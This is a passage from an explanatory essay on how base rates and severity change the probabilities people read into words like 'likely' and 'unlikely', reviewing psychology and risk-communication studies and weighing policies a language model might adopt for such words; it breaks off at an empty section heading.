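# How base rates and severity change the meaning of probability words, and whether AI models should follow

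## Probability words and how their meanings are measured

A probability word is a word or phrase that states how probable something is without giving a number, such as "likely", "possible" or "a slight chance". Doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and AI language models all use them. Psychologists have been asking people since at least the 1960s what numbers they attach to these words. The same word tends to receive a higher number when the event is more common (the base-rate effect) or the outcome is worse (the severity effect). A language model trained on human writing may show both effects, and its developers have to decide whether to keep them.

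Suppose a doctor tells a patient that "a stroke is unlikely". This statement involves three quantities. The word's conventional meaning is the range of probabilities for which English speakers would accept "unlikely". The speaker's estimate is the probability the doctor has in mind, say 2%. The reader's belief (here the listener's) is the probability the patient ends up with after combining the word with everything else the patient knows, including that an uncle had a stroke at fifty. These can differ even when nobody misuses the word. A doctor who thinks the probability is 2% and a doctor who thinks it is 20% can both say "unlikely", and a patient with good reason to think strokes are very rare can hear the word and still believe the probability is 1%.

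### From a single number to a curve

The quickest way to measure what a probability word means is to ask people what number they take it to stand for. Their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used two versions. In one, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and said what the writer meant by the probability word in each. In the other, 809 people from the same pool said what each phrase meant "to you", with no sentence around it. The first question is about the writer's estimate, and the second is about the phrase's conventional meaning. Neither is about the respondent's own view of the forecast, but that view can influence the answer. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a group of political forecasters who disagreed more about the meaning of most words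 in their own organisation's reports than about the same words in isolation. One suggested explanation is that the forecasters were partly giving their own view of the events.

A single number also doesn't show how vague the word is, so Wintle and colleagues asked for a minimum, a best and a maximum value. The minimum and maximum show the range of probabilities a word covers for one person, but not whether the word fits equally well across that range.

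A word's usage function gives each probability p between 0 and 1 a score μ(p), from 0 if the word does not fit that probability at all to 1 if it fits perfectly. (Researchers call these curves membership functions.) Experimenters obtain them in two main ways. In one, participants see two spinners, which are wheels of chance divided into sectors, and judge which one a word describes better and by how much. In the other, participants rate the fit directly. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could substitute for a given word. Joining the eleven points gives the curve.

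To reduce a curve to one number, a researcher can take its peak. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, a condensed version of their longer review, also give a measure that uses the whole curve. It is the average of all probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each one:

W = ∫₀¹ p·μ(p) dp / ∫₀¹ μ(p) dp

The division is necessary because a usage function is not a probability distribution, so the area under it need not equal 1. Suppose an invented curve for "likely" scores 0.2 at a probability of 0.5, 0.6 at 0.6, 1 at 0.7, 0.8 at 0.8, 0.4 at 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2.16 and the scores add up to 3, so W is 0.72. This is slightly above the peak at 0.7 because the scores above the peak are higher than those below it. Replacing p with (p − W)² in the integral in the numerator gives a measure of spread similar to a variance.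 Its square root in this example is about 0.11.

The shapes of the curves carry information that no single number would. Budescu and Wallsten report that 67% of people's curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and fell again, while 25% fell steadily from the low end. For someone with the second kind of curve, a one-in-a-thousand event is an excellent example of "unlikely". For someone with the first kind it may be a poor one, since the word fits best at some higher probability. (Some of the steadily falling curves may hide a peak very close to zero, where the experimenters did not test.)

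There is decent evidence that these measurements capture something real. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, compared three methods on the same words and found that the results agreed closely: the best single number, the acceptable range of numbers, and the words people accept for a given number. A tougher test used pairs of people. One member of each pair, the forecaster, saw a spinner and described the chance to the other, the bidder, who could not see it and had to bid for a gamble on the outcome. Budescu and Wallsten report that in about half the cases, the bidder's usage functions either gave the forecaster's word a perfect score at the intended probability or ranked it above every competing word there. In the same experiment, bidders systematically put a word closer to 0.5 than the forecasters who had chosen it did.

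Every usage function is specific to a context, even if that context is only a list of words. The base-rate effect and the severity effect both concern whether the function changes in a regular way from one context to another.

### How much people vary

Even for one person, a probability word can cover a wide range of probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu report that when experimenters asked people for a word's lower and upper limits, the median gap between the limits ran from about 0.1 for "almost certain" to over 0.5 for "possible".

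People also differ in how they use and interpret probability words. Twenty participants who described eleven spinner probabilities in their own words produced 111 different phrases. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* analyses an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as 40 to 50%.

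Group averages for probability words vary much less than individual answers. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. They found only modest variation for most expressions, with "possible" an exception, and took this as evidence that the words could be codified. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions and found highly significant differences between studies for 29 of them. The two findings are compatible, since a difference can be statistically significant and still small, but a single "human value" for a word is an average over different populations and different questions.

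*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) is the best summary for health risks. It reviews studies of people without medical training and reports pooled means of 10.0% for "rare", 17.7% for "unlikely", 58.7% for "common" and 71.9% for "likely". "Rare" and "common" are words for frequency, but in a sentence about one patient's risk they express a probability. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so some people gave "rare" a higher number than others gave "common".

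Mosteller and Youtz proposed that a modifier such as "very" halves a word's distance from the end of the scale. In these norms, "likely" has a pooled mean of 71.9%, so the rule predicts about 86% for "very likely", close to the pooled mean of 84.3%. The rule predicts 79% for "very common", but the pooled mean is 60.1%, hardly above "common" itself. The 60.1% mean comes from only three studies and has a confidence interval from 42 to 78%.

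### Two fixed lexicons

Numbers would avoid much of this, but people don't always want to use them. In a survey of 442 students that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, while 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. As a compromise, many organisations publish a fixed lexicon, a table that ties each probability word to a numerical range whatever the subject. Small committees of experts usually draw these tables up, as Ho and colleagues point out, and seldom test them on the people who will read them.

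The best-known example is the likelihood scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale. For the four terms that Ho and colleagues studied, the right-hand column below gives the ranges they derived from the usage functions of more than 300 Americans.

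| Term | IPCC range | Range from readers' usage functions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle and colleagues note that this is not intuitive, and that a reader could easily assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. The overlap also makes the two columns hard to compare in the middle of the scale, because Ho and colleagues' method divides the scale into adjoining ranges, one for each of only four words. The comparison is fairer at the top, where "very likely" starts at 75% for American readers and at 90% for the IPCC.

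The European Commission's bands for side effects, set out in its *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009), are much further from ordinary usage. They follow categories recommended by CIOMS III, an international working group on drug safety, according to the Croatian medicines agency HALMED's guide, *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compares the bands with the pooled lay means to see whether chatbots more closely resemble the bands or the lay means.

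| Word | Drug-label band | Pooled lay mean |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% |

A patient who reads that nausea is a "common" side effect may think they will probably get it, when the manufacturer means that at most one patient in ten will. For "rare", laypeople's average estimate is a hundred times the highest frequency the word is defined to cover.

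Some of the hundredfold gap probably comes from how researchers ask the question. People like round numbers. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of all answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five, so hardly anyone will volunteer 0.05%. One study in the Andreadis review instead offered women with breast cancer a set of fractions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare", which is the bottom of the official band. That format pushes answers down, since it allowed none above 1%, and the reviewers left the study out of their averages. The true gap for "rare" is therefore unknown. Rounding cannot explain the gap for "common", however, because 5% and 10% are round numbers and respondents still averaged 59%.

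The drug-label bands make sense in their own field. Most side effects affect a small minority of patients, so one that affects 5% is common by comparison. A pharmacologist who reads the word that way is adjusting it to the base rate, and the bands codify that adjustment. The IPCC uses one scale for every subject, and it warns authors in its guidance note that readers may adjust the words according to how large they think the consequences are.

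### Base rate, severity and three policies for a model

The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind happen, before anyone considers specific evidence about the case at hand. Severity is how bad the outcome would be. Their effects are hard to separate in an experiment because the worst events tend to be rare. Strokes, for example, are both rarer and more serious than colds, so an experimenter who compares "a cold is likely" with "a stroke is likely" has changed both base rate and severity. A lower base rate reduces the number people assign to "likely", while greater severity raises it, so the two effects might cancel out, or the more severe outcome might even get the lower number. Budescu and Wallsten mention a study in which some expressions received lower numbers for more severe outcomes, and they suggest the correlation between severity and rarity as the explanation. A clean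 test of the severity effect has to compare outcomes that differ in severity but happen equally often.

If people's readings do shift in these ways, the designers of a language model can choose among three policies. Mirroring means the model's link between words and numbers shifts with base rate and severity as people's does. The model would read "unlikely" as one number in a sentence about rain and another in a sentence about a stroke, and in its own writing it would use the word a person would use for that kind of event. Holding fixed means keeping the link the same in every context, as the IPCC's scale does. Compensating applies only when the model writes, and means choosing a different word to offset the expected shift in the reader's interpretation, so that the reader understands the intended number.

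People who say that a model should "correct" for the shifts could mean that it should hold its meanings fixed or that it should compensate, and the two lead to different wording. Suppose readers take "unlikely" to mean 20% for a minor complication and 30% for a grave one, and "very unlikely" to mean 10% and 20% respectively. A model that puts the chance of a grave complication at 20% will write "unlikely" if it holds its meanings fixed at the values for minor complications, and the reader will take that to mean 30%. If it compensates, it will write "very unlikely" and the reader will take that to mean 20%, but a colleague who looks the phrase up in the IPCC's table will find that it means at most 10%.

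## The base-rate effect: the same word means more for common events

Weather forecasters are a good group to test for the base-rate effect, because some of their probability words have official meanings. In rain forecasts, the US National Weather Service uses "slight chance" for 20%, "chance" for 30 to 50% and "likely" for 60 or 70%. Forecasters who use these definitions every day should have a more fixed sense of what the words mean than almost anyone else.

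In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox gave professional forecasters statements about medical situations and asked how probable the events were. Budescu and Wallsten report that the forecasters read "chance" as 39% on average when it referred to a soccer player's twisted ankle being a sprain, the usual outcome, rather than a break. The forecasters' average was 18% when "chance" referred to severe, life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare. The official range for "chance" includes 39%, but 18% is closer to "slight chance".

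The forecasters' answers show that a fixed meaning learned in one subject doesn't automatically carry over to another. Budescu and Wallsten go further and take the answers as a strong sign that nobody can legislate what the words mean. That seems too strong. The official table covers only rain and snow, so the forecasters broke no rule by reading "chance" differently in a sentence about ankles. The experiment didn't test whether forecasters keep to the table when the subject is rain.

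The ankle and flu-shot examples also differ in severity. Life-threatening reactions are much worse than a sprain, although a severity effect would have raised the flu-shot number and narrowed the gap. The second experiment was a cleaner test because students read pairs of forecasts that matched in content and differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, as judged by a separate group. For example, "probable" received a higher number in a forecast of snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in one for October.

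Averaged over nine probability words, the base-rate effect in this experiment was a little over 11 percentage points. Readings of neutral words such as "possible" and high words such as "likely" rose steeply with the base rate, while readings of low words such as "improbable" rose much less. Among frequency words, readings of "usually" also rose a lot, and readings of "rarely" only a little.

The eleven-point shift is small compared with the disagreement between individual readers, but it doesn't cancel out in a group average because it moves most readers in the same direction. The effect also seems robust. Budescu and Wallsten describe a 1994 replication by Shapiro and Wallsten with new scenarios and a wider range of base rates, and Weber and Hilton also found the effect in their work on severity.

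The effect depends on the base rate the reader has in mind, which may be wrong. Someone who believes that October snow is common in North Carolina should interpret the two snow forecasts the same way.

### Side effects and avalanches

In medicine, the obvious place to look for the effect is a drug's list of side effects. Budescu and Wallsten mention a 1979 study by Mapes in which physicians gave the same words different numbers depending on which medication's side effects the words described. Fischer and Jungermann (1996), in *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness*, examined whether "rarely" means the same thing for headaches as for blindness.

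Blindness is both rarer and worse than a headache, so any comparison of the two has to separate base rate from severity. One way to do this is to tell readers how often each problem occurs, but they may then anchor on those numbers. A reader who has just seen a percentage for headaches may stay close to it when asked what "rarely" means. This would exaggerate the base-rate effect and could hide a severity effect.

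Avalanche forecasts use probability words for an event that is rare on any one slope. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Ten of the 19 answered 50 or fewer. The answers ranged from 8 to 64 and averaged just under 48, whereas people ordinarily take "likely" to mean between 60% and 80%.

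The response format could account for much of the professionals' low average for "likely", which weakens the case for the base rate, one possible explanation that Ebert and colleagues offer. The professionals were only asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche. Ebert and colleagues gave the same task to several hundred recreational users of the forecasts, but randomly varied the response format. Users who got the "out of 100 slopes" format gave "likely" an average of 49.75, slightly more than the professionals. The average over all formats was 59.4, which implies an average of about 64 for the users who gave a percentage chance or a degree of certainty, within the ordinary range for "likely".

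It's also unclear that the forecasters had a low base rate in mind. In another part of the survey they estimated how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if a person crossed them, for each of the five danger levels. Their average was 41.5 for "considerable" danger and 63.8 for "high" danger. These are enormous overestimates. Ebert and colleagues work out from fatality rates among ski tourers that the true chance is roughly 1 in 1,000 per slope, averaged over danger levels. Someone who thinks that almost two slopes in three would avalanche on a high-danger day has no reason to mark "likely" down because avalanches are rare. (The forecasters may not really think this, since filling in five levels in order on a scale from 0 to 100 encourages people to spread their answers out.)

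A few individual answers fit the base-rate explanation. On the danger scale, "triggering is likely" describes the "high" level, and one published estimate puts the chance of triggering an avalanche at that level at 10% at most. A forecaster who knows this could sensibly answer 8. But the study didn't include a common event for comparison, so it can't show how much of the low average comes from rarity.

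### A word as evidence about the speaker

Why would a reader give "likely" a higher number for a common event? One explanation treats the reader as a detective. The reader doesn't know the speaker's estimate, but has some idea of which estimates are plausible for this kind of event, and some idea of which words people use for which estimates. The reader combines the two by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

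P(p | word) = P(p) × P(word | p) / Σ P(q) × P(word | q)

Here P(p) is the prior, the probability that the speaker's estimate is p, judged before the speaker says anything. P(word | p) is the chance that a speaker with that estimate would choose this word. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible estimate q and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The numerical reading is the average of the possible estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

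As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a speaker's estimate can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that speakers with these estimates say "likely" with probabilities 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. Before the speaker says anything, high estimates are plausible for a common event but not for a rare one.

| Speaker's estimate | Chance of saying "likely" | Prior, common event | Prior × chance | Prior, rare event | Prior × chance |
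|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.580 | 1.00 | 0.145 |

For the common event, the weighted average is (0.2 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.120 + 0.8 × 0.450) / 0.580, or about 73%. The same calculation for the rare event gives about 51%. For the rare event, speakers with an estimate of 0.2 hardly ever say "likely", but there are so many of them that they still make up more than a quarter of the people who say it.

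The second column of the table is the same for both events. A reader can therefore show a large base-rate effect while believing that people use "likely" in exactly the same way for every subject. The word's conventional meaning stays where it was, and what shifts is the reader's guess about the speaker's estimate. (That guess already includes the base rate, so a reader who lowers the 51% again because the event is rare has counted the base rate twice.)

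Now suppose that speakers with the three estimates say "unlikely" with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. With the same priors, the reading is about 32% for the common event and 22% for the rare one. This 10-point shift is smaller than the 22-point shift for "likely", which resembles the asymmetry that Wallsten and colleagues found. When an event is rare, most speakers already have low estimates, so "unlikely" adds little information and can lower the reading only slightly.

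The asymmetry depends on the priors, though. Suppose the chances of using each word stay the same but both events are more common, one with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three estimates and the other with priors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. "Likely" then moves from 64% to 78% and "unlikely" from 25% to 42%, so the low word shifts slightly more than the high one. The inference account therefore predicts that low words move less when the events compared run from rare to fairly common, but that the pattern can reverse when they run from fairly common to nearly certain. An experiment with enough very common events could test this.

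A second prediction is that the base-rate effect should be smaller when readers think the speaker is well informed. The prior describes the speaker's possible estimates, which are more spread out when the speaker has good evidence about the particular case. A forecaster who has only the calendar will give nearly the same estimate for snow on every October day, while one with satellite pictures will sometimes be almost sure of snow and sometimes almost sure of none. In the example, the average estimate for the rare event is 27.5%. Suppose a better-informed speaker's estimate is always 0.2 or 0.8, with priors of 0.875 and 0.125. The average is still 27.5%, but readers would now take "likely" to mean 63% instead of 51%.

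### Are readers just averaging?

Wallsten and colleagues had a simpler description of their second experiment. The readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. If M is the number a reader gives the word in isolation, B is the base rate and w is the weight on the word, the reading is

R = w × M + (1 − w) × B

Suppose M is 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely", and the word gets two-thirds of the weight. The average estimates in the table's two sets of priors are 59% and 27.5%. With the higher base rate, "likely" reads as about 66% and "unlikely" as 33%. With the lower one, they read as about 56% and 22.5%. The difference is 10.5 points for both words, and it would be the same for any other word, because M cancels out when we subtract one reading from the other.

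Averaging with a single weight therefore predicts no asymmetry, but there was a clear one. The theory can fit this result if low-probability words get a larger weight than high-probability words, though that assumes the asymmetry without explaining it. The inference account does somewhat better, since it predicts the right pattern from assumptions that are at least plausible for the kinds of event people usually ask about.

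The accounts differ more sharply for very rare events. Suppose a reader thinks an event has a 1% base rate and then hears it called "unlikely". If the word means 18% in isolation and gets half the weight, averaging raises the reader's estimate to 9.5%. It is strange that a word that seems to play down the event would make it look almost ten times as probable. Under the inference account, the reader's estimate may barely change. Many speakers with an estimate of 1% would be willing to say "unlikely", so the word gives the reader little reason to think this speaker's estimate is higher. The reader's estimate could still rise if they expect such speakers to choose something stronger, like "very unlikely".

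The forecasters' 18% for life-threatening effects of a flu shot looks more like averaging, since presumably none of them thought the base rate was anywhere near that high. But it's hard to conclude much from one number. A speaker who mentions a "chance" of such an effect may seem to know something about the patient, which would raise the reading under the inference account too. People also avoid very small numbers when answering questions like this, and a few large answers can pull up an average.

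A more serious problem is that individual readers may not be averaging at all. Suppose six readers ignore the base rate and answer 70%, while four ignore the word and answer 30%. The group's mean is 54%, the same as if every reader had given the word a weight of 0.6 and the base rate a weight of 0.4, though none of them averaged anything. Shapiro and Wallsten had the same people judge the base rates and interpret the words, so they could analyse individuals. According to Budescu and Wallsten, these results suggested that the averaging might have been an artefact of analysing groups, and that relatively few people use base rates at all when they read words for low probabilities.

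This is also a problem for the inference account. If the asymmetry arises because many readers ignore the base rate for low words and a minority use it, then a formula for one ideal reader can match the group average without describing how individual readers interpret the words. Choosing between these explanations requires data on individuals, but most published results are group means.

### "More than expected"

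The other rival explanation is that the word's meaning is relative. A tall child can be shorter than most adults, because "tall" here means tall for a child. Perhaps "likely" similarly means "more probable than one would expect for this kind of event". If so, a speaker could properly call an event with an estimated 30% chance "likely" when such events usually have a 5% chance, and a reader who knows that usual chance would take the word to mean a low probability. Some of the Scottish forecasters may think this way. Ebert and colleagues suggest that a forecaster might regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high.

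The relative view and the inference account both predict the base-rate effect, so another experiment in which people turn words into numbers won't easily show which is right. The two make different predictions about usage functions, the curves that show how well people think a word fits each probability. People rating that fit are given the probability, so they have no speaker's estimate to infer. If the meaning of "likely" is fixed and the base-rate effect comes from inference, its curve should be the same for common and rare events, but if "likely" means "more than expected", the curve should differ between them.

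Tsao and Wallsten ran a similar test in 1994, which Budescu and Wallsten summarise. They measured usage functions in situations with either two or four possible outcomes. The function for "even chance" tended to peak at 0.5 with two outcomes and at 0.25 with four. With four outcomes, words for high probabilities became better descriptions of fairly low probabilities, and words for low probabilities became worse ones. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that people judge the words against a neutral point of 1/n, where n is the number of possible outcomes.

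That is decent evidence that the meaning itself can change, and the inference account with fixed usage doesn't explain it. But it doesn't settle whether base rates change the meaning. "Even chance" could mean that all the outcomes have equal chances, in which case 25% is the literal meaning when there are four. Wallsten and Budescu also say that the number of outcomes mattered especially for low and medium phrases, while in the base-rate experiments interpretations of the low words shifted least. If the two effects had the same cause, one would expect the same words to be sensitive to both. In 1995 Wallsten and Budescu noted that nobody had directly tested whether changes in usage functions could represent the effects of context.

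The neutral point could partly explain why the meanings of low words shift less with the base rate. According to Budescu and Wallsten, Shapiro and Wallsten explained the difference by tying low words to the narrow range of probabilities below a neutral point, which is never above 0.5 and is often much lower. But a narrow range isn't enough to produce the asymmetry. If the neutral point falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the middle of the range below it falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the middle of the range above it falls by the same amount, from 0.75 to 0.625. Something else must keep interpretations of low words steady. For example, readers may ignore the base rate when they see a low word.

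Some evidence also comes from how people choose words. Gonzales and Frenck-Mestre wrote short scenarios in French that varied the background information, such as the base rate, while usually keeping the event's actual probability constant. According to Budescu and Wallsten, people's verbal responses varied more with the base rate than their numerical responses did, as one would expect if words express how a probability compares with a standard. However, only a fraction of the results were statistically significant, and people could rate only a few phrases.

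In Teigen's experiments with Norwegian phrases, adding more possible outcomes didn't change how many people preferred a high phrase like "great chances" to a low one like "small chances" for a particular outcome. Teigen thought this showed that people overestimate probabilities more when there are more outcomes. Budescu and Wallsten think people may have judged the probabilities well enough but applied a lower standard for "great". We can't tell from the choice of phrase alone which explanation is right.

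If the meaning of probability words were fully relative to the base rate, a speaker could call a very probable event "unlikely". For example, if an airline's flights nearly always land on time, the speaker could use the word for an 80% chance that today's flight will do so, because 80% is lower than expected, but that doesn't sound like normal English. A neutral point of 1/n avoids this problem because it can't be higher than 0.5, but it isn't the base rate. The most plausible account is probably that the standard for a word moves somewhat with context, and that readers also infer the speaker's estimate from what they know about the event.

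### Context changes how a number feels

Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and had them rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. Context changed the ratings even when the forecast was the same, such as "70%". This is unexpected on both the inference account, because the speaker has stated the estimate, and the relative view, because a number isn't relative to anything.

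Some of this effect could be sensible, since a reader who hears an expert's 70% may have other reasons to think the event more or less probable than that. But Windschitl and Weber found that an event's representativeness (roughly, how well it fits the reader's picture of the situation) can also produce the effect, independently of the base rate the reader believes. They suggest that people judge certainty partly by following rules and partly by association, and that the two can lead to different judgments.

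Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad (2002), in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, describe a girl reaching into a jar of nine cookies, two of which are chocolate chip. People felt less certain that she would get a chocolate chip cookie when the other seven were all oatmeal than when they were seven different kinds, though her chance was 2 in 9, or 22%, either way. That is well below a neutral point of 1/2 for two kinds of cookie and above a neutral point of 1/8 for eight kinds, so the result fits the relative view. It also fits a simpler habit of comparing chocolate chip with the most common other kind.

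Windschitl and colleagues had 188 students read about invented diseases. Two of the diseases had similar symptoms and each affected 12% of women. One affected 4% of men and the other 20%, and the researchers swapped these rates between two groups of students. Women seemed less vulnerable to a disease when men had the higher rate. The students then used the rates to decide which of the two diseases a woman called Anna was more likely to have. The rates gave no reason to prefer either, but 71% of one group and 56% of the other chose the disease that was rarer among men.

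Poor memory explains little of this. The researchers also asked the students to recall the rates, and for three of the four main diseases, the comparison group's rate had no significant effect on the rate they remembered for the target group. Students could remember 12% and still feel that it was high if the comparison rate was 4%, or low if it was 20%. The experiment didn't ask them to put the risk into words, but people who feel this way would probably be more willing to call a disease "likely" in women when few men get it. A reader who assumes that everyone with an estimate of 12% chooses words the same way would then misjudge what some of them mean.

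## The severity effect: the same word means more for worse outcomes

To test for a severity effect, an experimenter needs outcomes that differ in how bad they are but occur equally often. These are hard to find because the worst outcomes tend to be rare, and people take the same word to mean a lower probability when the outcome is rare. Researchers have tried several ways to get around this problem since 1990, some much better than others.

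### Warts, ulcers and skin cancer

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people to imagine a doctor using a phrase such as "slight chance" about conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and to say what probability the doctor had in mind. At first, people gave lower probabilities for the more serious conditions, the opposite of a severity effect.

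Weber (1994) explains in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that most people gave "slight chance" a higher number for gastric disturbances than for skin cancer because they thought gastric disturbances were more common. People who thought they were equally likely to get either gave the higher number for skin cancer. Overall, once Weber and Hilton controlled for base rates, people gave probability words higher numbers for more severe outcomes.

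This kind of control relies on people's own judgements of how common each condition is, which are noisy. Noise can leave some of rarity's influence in place, but that should shrink the measured severity effect and is unlikely to create a false one. Suppose rarity lowers the reading for cancer by 12 points and severity raises it by 8. If the control removes only three-quarters of rarity's influence, the remaining 3 points make the severity effect look like 5 points instead of 8.

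A more serious worry is that skin cancer differs from gastric disturbances in many ways besides severity, such as how quickly it develops and how treatable it is. Some of these differences could vary along with severity and cause the effect attributed to it. Weber and Hilton found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained. The sample was also small. Andreadis and colleagues counted 85 undergraduates and had "moderate concern" about the risk of bias.

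Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), describe the experiment differently. In their account, Weber and Hilton told participants that the conditions were equally common, and the numbers participants gave rose with severity, then fell for life-threatening conditions. This doesn't strictly contradict Weber, since skin cancer could receive a lower number than ulcers but a higher one than gastric disturbances. But if the fall is real, the numbers rise with severity only up to a point. Alternatively, participants may not have believed that cancer was as common as the other conditions. Most later experiments compared only two levels of severity, so they can't show whether the numbers rise and then fall.

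### A hurricane and some snow flurries

Patt and Schrag ran their own experiment with 152 science students at Boston University. Each student answered a single question from one of four versions of a questionnaire, with 38 students per version. Two of the versions asked the student to imagine watching the weather report in early September. In one, a powerful hurricane near Bermuda might hit land near Boston and devastate the region. In the other, a cold front might bring a few snow flurries. In both, the forecaster calls the event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and the student picks one of seven probability ranges from the IPCC's scale.

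The students gave the hurricane the lower probability, most often 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag concluded that people expect forecasters to exaggerate dangers, so they lower their estimates to compensate.

The base-rate effect could produce the same result. A student in Boston has seen a lot of snow and probably no devastating hurricane, and anyone who thinks the hurricane is rarer should give it a lower probability, whatever they believe about forecasters. The students may not have thought this, because snow in early September is also uncommon, and both scenarios mention a more usual outcome. Such hurricanes usually hit the Carolinas or head out to sea, and such cold fronts usually bring thunderstorms. Patt and Schrag didn't ask how common the students thought the two events were, so nobody can separate the effects of rarity and severity in their data.

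The response scale also makes the size of the difference hard to judge. The boundary between the two most common answers is at 10%, so a student whose estimate falls from 11% to 9% changes category. A small shift in many students' estimates could therefore look like a large one.

The other two versions of the questionnaire were about speakers. Each student played a forecaster who had a 10% estimate from the National Weather Service, considered it a good one, and had to describe it to viewers using one of the IPCC's seven terms. Students most often chose "unlikely" for both events. But more of them chose "medium likelihood", "likely" or even "very likely" for the hurricane than for the flurries, and more chose "very unlikely" or a term meaning an even lower probability for the flurries.

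This looks like exaggeration in response to severity, but rarity could also explain it. If "likely" partly means "more probable than one would expect", then 10% is a high chance for an event that almost never happens, and a stronger word is appropriate. Rarity alone could therefore explain the results in both halves of the experiment, as the table shows.

| | Number a reader gives for the same word | Word a speaker chooses for the same number |
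|---|---|---|
| The event is rarer | Lower | Stronger, if the speaker compares it with the usual chance |
| The outcome is worse | Higher, if there is a severity effect | Stronger, if speakers exaggerate dangers |

Rarity lowers the number readers give a probability word and severity raises it, but both lead speakers to choose a stronger word. If the worse outcomes in an experiment are also rarer, it will tend to hide a severity effect in readers and inflate one in speakers. Readers giving the worse outcome a higher number anyway is therefore fairly good evidence of a severity effect, while speakers choosing a stronger word for it is much weaker evidence.

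The direction of the effect in readers matters for fixed lexicons like the IPCC's. Patt and Schrag worried that such a lexicon would lead people to underestimate the chance of catastrophes, because readers would correct for an exaggeration that wasn't there. In their example, a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting and would do $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $1 million. People who take the chance to be 5% expect a loss of only $500,000. If they also take a 10% chance of flurries to be 15%, and flurries would cost $10,000, that adds just $500, which is far too little to offset the first error. But if readers raise their estimates for worse outcomes, a fixed lexicon makes catastrophes seem too probable.

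### Keeping the event the same

The cleanest solution is to keep the event the same and change only its consequences, as Harris and Corner (2011) did in *Communicating Environmental Risks*. Their basic scenario describes a three-foot rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", the phrase Patt and Schrag had used. In one version the rise would submerge a flat island, while in the other high cliffs protect the island. The base rate is the same in both versions because the rise is the same.

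Readers took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. Harris and Corner found a severity effect in three experiments, with 101, 83 and 191 participants. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.04. This measure is the variation in answers explained by severity, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor in the experiment explains.

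For two groups of equal size, it converts to a difference in standard deviations, d, by the formula

d = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

This gives differences of about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. Their size in percentage points depends on how much individuals' readings of the phrase vary. If the standard deviation were 15 points, for example, the differences would be about 9, 9 and 6 points.

These experiments are the best evidence that severity itself makes people take the same word to mean a higher probability, but their participants were just whoever was easy to recruit. In one condition of the third experiment, the difference went the other way, although it wasn't statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, an occasional reversal in a small subgroup is not surprising, but this one could also mean that the effect depends on some detail of the scenario.

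The probability of the rise can't depend on whether the island has cliffs, so the experiments rule out the base rate as an explanation. But they don't show that the word's conventional meaning has changed, because a reader may expect a speaker to talk differently about a rise that would destroy an island.

### Two equally common illnesses

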